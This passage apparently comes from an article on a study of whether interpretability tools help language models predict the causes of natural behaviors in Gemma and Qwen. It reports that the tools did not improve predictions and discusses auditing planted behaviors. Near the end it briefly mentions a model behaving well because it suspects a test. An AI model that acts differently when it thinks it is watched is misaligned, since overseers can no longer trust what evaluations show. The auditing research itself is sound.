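3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways and collects 30 new responses each time. A separate model counts how often the behavior occurs.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function that picks a random number and has parameters named "max" and "min". Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

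Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was 15 points or less. After removing vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma. The false claims are plausible because the agent had selected those edits as promising enough to try.

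Another language model, the predictor, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. Its input was the conversation, either alone or with the results of up to five calls to an interpretability tool. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in free text. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for telling true claims from false ones.

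| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. More tool calls did not help. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, and that did not help either. Karvonen had also led the work on activation oracles, so the researchers had no obvious reason to understate how well the tools work.

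The tools did affect the predictions, but the good and bad effects canceled out. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus became better at recognizing edits that make no difference (from 74% correct to 81%) and worse at recognizing those that do (from 73% to 63%). The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never linked them. In a sample of 479 true claims, a judge found only three for which the descriptions explicitly stated the cause.

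Karvonen and colleagues think tools that read a model's activations have done better on planted behaviors than on natural ones because narrow fine-tuning often puts a concept into the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as the secret word in a guessing game. An auditor only has to notice it. A natural behavior usually depends on something already in the prompt, so seeing the same concept in the activations tells the auditor little that is new.

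### What the comparison leaves open

This is the most direct evidence so far that success on planted behaviors may not carry over, but the contrast is less clear than it looks because the tools' record on planted behaviors is also mixed. In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models.

The task changed as well as the origin of the behavior. Unlike an auditor, the predictor already knows the behavior and has to judge a possible cause. The tools might fail at this task on planted behaviors too. A cleaner test would ask the predictor the same kind of question about a model organism, such as whether one that mentions submarines would still do so if the prompt described a trade dispute instead of a war. If the tools helped there but not on natural behavior, planting would be the likely reason.

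Some researchers argue that interpretability tools are meant to suggest explanations rather than to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behavior. They described each behavior to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and both models named the cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. In these cases the explanation was not hard to reach without the tool, but four cases are too few to show that tools never suggest anything new.

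The predictors could only read the target model's activations, not change them or rerun the model on an edited prompt, because either could come close to revealing the answer. This restriction ruled out activation patching and steering, so the negative result is not evidence about methods that find circuits by intervention. A host that ran submitted code on such a test would have to enforce the same restriction, or entrants could perform the experiment themselves.

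Natural behaviors are fairly cheap to renew. An evaluation run on one target model cost about $3,300 in fees for Claude, excluding computing time for the target model, and a newly released model supplies behaviors that no developer has seen. But the procedure covers only frequent behavior that changes when someone edits the prompt. Interpretability would be most valuable for questions that prompt edits cannot settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Neither planted behaviors nor prompt experiments yet provide a direct check in those cases.
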